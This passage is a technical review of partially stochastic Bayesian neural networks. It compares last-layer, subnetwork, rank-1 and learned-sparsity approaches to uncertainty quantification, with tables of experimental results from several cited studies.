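The simplest design is a Bayesian last layer. Deterministic earlier layers turn the input $x$ into features $\phi(x)$. Only the output weights $w$ in $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$ are random. With fixed features and a Gaussian likelihood, this is Bayesian linear regression, so the posterior has an exact formula. Prediction is fast because each extra draw of $w$ repeats only the last multiplication.

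One can train a network with only some random weights in two stages, first fitting all the weights deterministically and then inferring a distribution over the weights chosen to be random while the rest stay fixed. Alternatively, one can maximise the ELBO jointly over the deterministic weights and the variational posterior.

Daxberger and colleagues (2021) make only a subnetwork random, choosing individual weights from anywhere in the network, so that they can use a better approximation for the weights that matter most. A full covariance matrix has half a trillion distinct entries for a million weights, but only 50 million for 10,000 weights. In one version, they train the network, estimate the variance of each weight with SWAG, and fit a full-covariance Laplace approximation to the weights with the largest variances. They also multiply the prior variance by the ratio of total weights to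 random weights, which compensates for the smaller number of random weights but weakens the prior on each one.

Dusenberry and colleagues made no individual weight random. Their rank-1 method multiplies each deterministic weight $w_{ij}$ by two random numbers, one for its output unit and one for its input:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,r_i\,s_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad W' = W\circ rs^\top,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Training minimises

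$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(r)q(s)}[\log p(D\mid W,r,s)] + \mathrm{KL}(q(r)\Vert p(r)) + \mathrm{KL}(q(s)\Vert p(s)) - \log p(W),$$

in which the last term is ordinary weight decay on $W$. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights but only 1,024 multipliers. Narrowing every multiplier's distribution to a tenth of its prior's width adds about 1,900 nats, compared with 474,000 for the weights themselves.

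The noise is also easier to control. In the earlier example of a unit with 512 inputs, independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 in every weight gave a noise variance of 5.1, against a signal variance of 2. If the unit instead has deterministic weights and one output multiplier with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the noise variance is 0.02. Each training example can have its own multipliers with little extra computation, because the layer only has to scale its inputs by $s$ and its sums by $r$. Using separate multipliers removes the noise that examples in a batch would otherwise share, which larger batches can't average away.

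Because so few quantities were random, Dusenberry and colleagues could use a mixture of several Gaussians as the variational posterior. A mixture of ten adds 0.4% to the parameter count of a ResNet-50, whereas a deep ensemble of ten networks adds 900%. On CIFAR-10, performance improved as the mixture grew from one component to eight and fell at sixteen, possibly because each batch then held fewer different images, and the main experiments used four components.

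On clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the rank-1 Wide ResNet had better accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration than both the deterministic network and the fully Bayesian one, which had underperformed the deterministic network. Rank-1 networks also beat the deterministic ResNet-50 on ImageNet and the deterministic recurrent network on hospital records. Part of the gain comes from averaging several solutions, as an ensemble does. Dusenberry and colleagues compared their method with BatchEnsemble, which uses a similar mixture but gives each component fixed multipliers. They found that the mixture mainly improved accuracy, while noise within the components further improved log-likelihood and calibration.

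### How few random weights are enough

A network with few random weights might seem unable to represent complicated uncertainty. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, proved that this is not so. For a target with $m$ dimensions, $m$ random biases are enough to approximate any continuous conditional distribution of the target given the input, provided that they are in a suitable place and a later layer is wide enough. The argument has three steps:

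1. Write the target as a function $g(z,x)$ of the input $x$ and independent Gaussian noise $z$. For a single target, one can turn $z$ into a uniform random number and look up the corresponding quantile of the distribution at $x$. The theorem assumes that some such $g$ is continuous.
2. Use one hidden layer to carry both $x$ and $z$ forward without losing information. Some units have deterministic weights and encode the input, and $m$ others have random biases that supply the noise.
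3. Use the remaining deterministic layers to approximate $g$, which a wide enough network can do for any continuous function.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. It matters mainly for regression, since a deterministic classifier can already output any set of class probabilities. In regression, a Gaussian last layer can't represent every predictive distribution because, with fixed features, its predictions are always Gaussian.

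Step 2 also fails if every unit in a layer is noisy, because the layer can lose information about the input. Sharma and colleagues demonstrated this by training two small networks, each with two hidden layers, to match the mean and variance of artificial data. One had distributions over all its weights, with standard deviations of at least 0.25, and the other had one random bias. Only the network with one random bias matched the mean. The training objective had no KL term, so noise alone caused the poor fit. However, the experiment imposed the lower limit on the noise, and ordinary variational training could go below it.

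Linhard and Filippone (2026), in *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity*, tested how much the position of the random weights matters. Their target distribution has two peaks, so no Gaussian prediction can match it. They fitted each network directly to the distribution without a prior, then measured the Wasserstein-1 distance to the truth on held-out inputs. This is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other:

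| Random part of the network | Error |
|---|---|
| Noise supplied as an extra input | 0.053 |
| One first-layer bias | 0.074 |
| One first-layer weight | 0.284 |
| All 64 output-layer parameters | 0.495 |
| Nothing | 0.686 |
| Everything, with standard deviations fixed at 1 | 5.411 |
| Everything, with learned standard deviations | 0.111 |

Two samples from the true distribution differ by 0.020, so no method can do better. A single random bias came close to the best result, while randomising the whole output layer improved only modestly on a deterministic network. A random first-layer weight does worse than a bias because it multiplies the input, so its noise disappears when the input is zero.

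The last two rows show that a fully random network can still fit well if training can shrink the noise. An ordinary Bayesian network can shrink it too, but the KL term in its objective penalizes doing so, and this experiment omits that term.

### Comparisons under four inference methods

Sharma and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and mean-field variational inference to compare networks in which all weights are random with networks in which only some are. Across eight data sets, they found no systematic benefit from making all weights random.

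The Monte Carlo experiments used small regression networks and made more and more of the weights random, starting with those that were largest after deterministic training. On ordinary test data, predictions improved at first, then stopped improving. When the test data came from a gap in the range of one input, adding more random weights eventually made predictions worse. The sampler does not use a mean-field $q$, so neither result depends on the mean-field approximation. But the posterior was tempered on two of the three data sets, with $T = 1/6$ for yacht and $T = 1/8$ for energy, so most of these runs do not test the ordinary posterior.

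With the Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet 16-4 with random input and output layers had a slightly better test log-likelihood than a fully random version, with 900 times fewer random weights. Both versions used linearised predictions and the same kind of covariance. The partly random network also beat one whose random weights were chosen by the method of Daxberger and colleagues, even though that network had a more flexible covariance. With SWAG, making only the input layer and first block random consistently worked better than making all weights random.

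The variational experiment bears most directly on underfitting. It used the Wide ResNet 28-10 again, with joint training and five weight draws per prediction:

| Random weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 0.187 | 79.3% | 0.862 |
| All | 94.7% | 0.214 | 77.7% | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 95.7% | 0.187 | 79.5% | 0.861 |
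| Output layer | 95.6% | 0.189 | 78.9% | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 95.6% | 0.168 | 79.0% | 0.834 |

All three partially random networks did better than the fully random one, using settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the deterministic and fully random networks. Sharma and colleagues also tried other arrangements, some of which did not perform well, and the best arrangement differed between inference methods. The evidence therefore shows only that a good choice of random weights usually exists.

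Having fewer terms in the KL sum cannot fully explain the result in the last row. In the standard version of this architecture, the last block has over seven million weights, and narrowing all their posteriors to a tenth of the prior's width would add about 13 million nats to the KL term. The position of the noise may matter more, because noise near the output passes through fewer layers and has less chance to build up.

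Making a weight deterministic also changed how strongly the prior regularized its mean. The random weights had a prior standard deviation of 0.1. The deterministic weights apparently had a weight decay of 0.0004 (the paper prints $4\cdot10^4$), which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of roughly 0.2. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a weaker prior rather than less noise.

These image results are consistent with the view that making all weights random causes underfitting, but they can't confirm it because they cover only test data, not training losses. The paper's only direct test of fit is the small experiment that matched means and variances.

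### Removing symmetries

Rochussen (2024), in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, argues that partial randomness might also help because it can remove the equivalent posterior peaks that come from swapping hidden units. Two units with different constant weights are no longer interchangeable. Fixing a whole layer, as Sharma and colleagues did, has the same effect on the units that feed into it.

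Rochussen chose the constant weights in a pattern designed to make every hidden unit distinct. A light version fixes few weights and a heavy version many. Most of the runs set each constant to $c$ or $-c$ at random and learned $c$ during training, while others set the constants to zero. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units, and mean-field inference fitted the other weights to data on the energy efficiency of buildings. These are average test results over six runs, with the counts worked out from the pattern:

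| Constant weights, out of 3,000 | Choice | Value | Root mean squared error | Log-likelihood per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.115 | 0.684 |
| 57 | Patterned | $\pm c$ | 0.089 | 0.971 |
| 57 | Random | $\pm c$ | 0.093 | 0.909 |
| 57 | Patterned | Zero | 0.119 | 0.671 |
| 1,254 | Patterned | $\pm c$ | 0.076 | 1.027 |
| 1,254 | Random | $\pm c$ | 0.096 | 0.877 |
| 1,254 | Patterned | Zero | 0.107 | 0.728 |

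Fixing just 2% of the weights at $\pm c$ improved the log-likelihood considerably, so the improvement can't come mainly from having fewer random weights. Fixing the same weights at zero didn't improve it. Rochussen's explanation is that many random weights are also close to zero, so units with missing connections can remain nearly interchangeable.

The pattern did better than random selection, but the standard deviations overlap, so the advantage is uncertain. Random selection may also break many symmetries, since it gives different units different constants. Symmetry could plausibly matter in a network this small. The invariance gap due to swaps is at most about 300 nats, or half a nat for each of the roughly 600 training examples.

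The results could also be explained by a noiseless signal. A constant weight of size $c$ carries a signal without adding noise or a KL penalty, while a constant of zero carries no signal. To separate the two explanations, one could set all the weights leaving one input to the same $c$. The hidden units would then remain interchangeable, so any improvement would have to come from the noiseless signal.

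### Learning which weights to randomise

Linhard and Filippone also use an algorithm to choose which weights are random. It gives every weight its own prior standard deviation and adjusts these until the means and covariances of the network's prior predictions approximately match those of a chosen Gaussian process. This stage uses the training inputs but not the targets.

A penalty pushes unneeded prior standard deviations to zero. Each one depends on a product of three factors, $u = \omega_1\omega_2\omega_3$, and the penalty is proportional to $(\omega_1^2+\omega_2^2+\omega_3^2)/3$. For a given $u$, the minimum of this average is $|u|^{2/3}$. The slope of this minimum becomes infinite as $u$ approaches zero, so small values tend to reach exactly zero. A weight whose prior standard deviation falls below 0.01 becomes deterministic. Unlike a pruned weight, it can still take any value during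 training, so the network keeps its full capacity.

On the two-peaked target, the error stayed near 0.06 whether 6.5% or 99.6% of the weights were deterministic. Randomly reassigning the learned standard deviations across layers raised the error by a factor of up to about 100, but reassigning them within layers had no effect, as expected when a layer's units are interchangeable.

The choice of which weights to make random mattered less on eight standard regression and classification data sets. Here Linhard and Filippone sampled the random weights with a stochastic-gradient Markov chain and optimised the others. The learned choice left about half the weights deterministic and matched or beat making all weights random in average rank on all six measures. Choosing the same number of weights at random did about as well overall. A selected subnetwork with 10% of its weights random had the worst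 average rank on every measure.

One large difference, on the wine-quality data, does not show up in the averages. The test negative log-likelihood there was 1.05 when all weights were random, 2.21 when the choice of which weights to make random was learned, and 3.31 when those weights were picked at random.

### Whether the last layer is enough

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, compared distributions over the last layer with distributions over all the weights of a linearised network. Their theory compares the evidence for the two models in wide networks before training. The last-layer model was at a disadvantage only when the number of examples was much larger than the network's width, and this disadvantage disappeared in small trained networks.

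The experiments covered regression, image classification up to ImageNet, and a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on film reviews. Neither the full version nor the last-layer version was consistently better. The film review experiment measured how well uncertainty separated correct predictions from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The full version scored 0.842 and the last-layer version 0.823, a difference within the variation between runs. The last-layer version needed about a tenth of the time and less than a third of the memory.

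Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion with mean-field networks that they did not linearise. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, a harder collection that includes shrunken ImageNet pictures. They then tested whether its uncertainty could distinguish the test images from photographs of house numbers, using the same scale from chance to perfect:

| Training data | Random layers | Accuracy | Detection of unfamiliar images |
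|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | 91.5% | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | Last | 92.5% | 0.890 |
| CINIC-10 | All | 81.5% | 0.862 |
| CINIC-10 | Last | 82.4% | 0.810 |

The last-layer network was about one percentage point more accurate than the fully random network on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which is consistent with less underfitting. It detected unfamiliar images equally well on CIFAR-10 but clearly less well on CINIC-10. The results are single figures without error bars, and the last-layer networks used settings tuned for fully random networks, so better tuning might narrow the detection gap.

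These studies disagree less than they seem to. Wilson and colleagues added uncertainty around networks that already fitted their data, and in classification they trained each linearised sample to reproduce the original network's outputs. Their experiments therefore do not test whether making all weights random causes underfitting. Klein and colleagues, by contrast, trained with the noise present.

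If two inputs produce the same features, the last layer must give them the same prediction and the same uncertainty. It will therefore fail to detect an unfamiliar image whenever the earlier layers discard what makes the image unusual.

A random last layer can also harm the fit. In Sharma and colleagues' variational experiment, it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 but raised the negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 from 0.862 to 0.933. With 100 classes instead of 10, the output layer has ten times as many weights, but a perfect fit improves the log-likelihood over guessing by only twice as many nats, so the KL term has more influence. This would explain the difference between the datasets, but not why the result was better when the last block was also random.

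### Approximate posteriors or deterministic training again

In the small networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, making all the weights random gave no advantage over making only some random on ordinary test data, and did worse in the gaps. This is evidence that partial randomness does more than approximate the full posterior with less computation, which is how some researchers regard it. If it did only that, more accurate inference over all the weights should do at least as well. Fixing some weights also gives a different distribution from averaging over them. In the linear model with eleven random weights, the variance is correct along the data but far too small elsewhere, so a poor approximation to the posterior can still predict well near the training data.

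For large networks, nobody knows the full posterior accurately enough to use it as a standard. Sharma and colleagues re-examined the near-exact CIFAR-10 chains of Izmailov and colleagues. All three chains predicted the same class for 90% of the ordinary test images, but for less than 60% of images with some kinds of corruption. Artificial chains made by resampling one of the originals agreed more than 94% of the time, so the small number of samples doesn't explain the disagreement.

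Partial randomness might also help only because it makes the network almost deterministic again. That would explain why the Wide ResNet with a random input layer gave nearly the same results as deterministic training, but not why the network with a random output layer and last block had a clearly better log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 than the deterministic network.

The regression results of Linhard and Filippone allow a more exact check. Their settings suggest an assumed noise variance of 0.1. A network that makes a single prediction with this noise has an average negative log-likelihood of

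$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi\times0.1) + \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{2\times0.1}.$$

The table compares this value, calculated from the reported errors, with the negative log-likelihood that they measured:

| Data set | Random selection, measured | Random selection, single prediction | Full randomness, measured | Full randomness, single prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
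| Wine | 3.31 | 3.31 | 1.05 | 2.39 |
| Bike sharing | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boston housing | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

With random selection, the two values agree on all four data sets, so the random weights added almost no spread to the predictions. These networks matched fully random ones in average rank, though their uncertainty was like that of deterministic networks. Making all the weights random did add spread, which worsened the log-likelihood on concrete and bike sharing, where the assumed noise was already large enough, and greatly improved it on wine, where the assumed noise was far too small.
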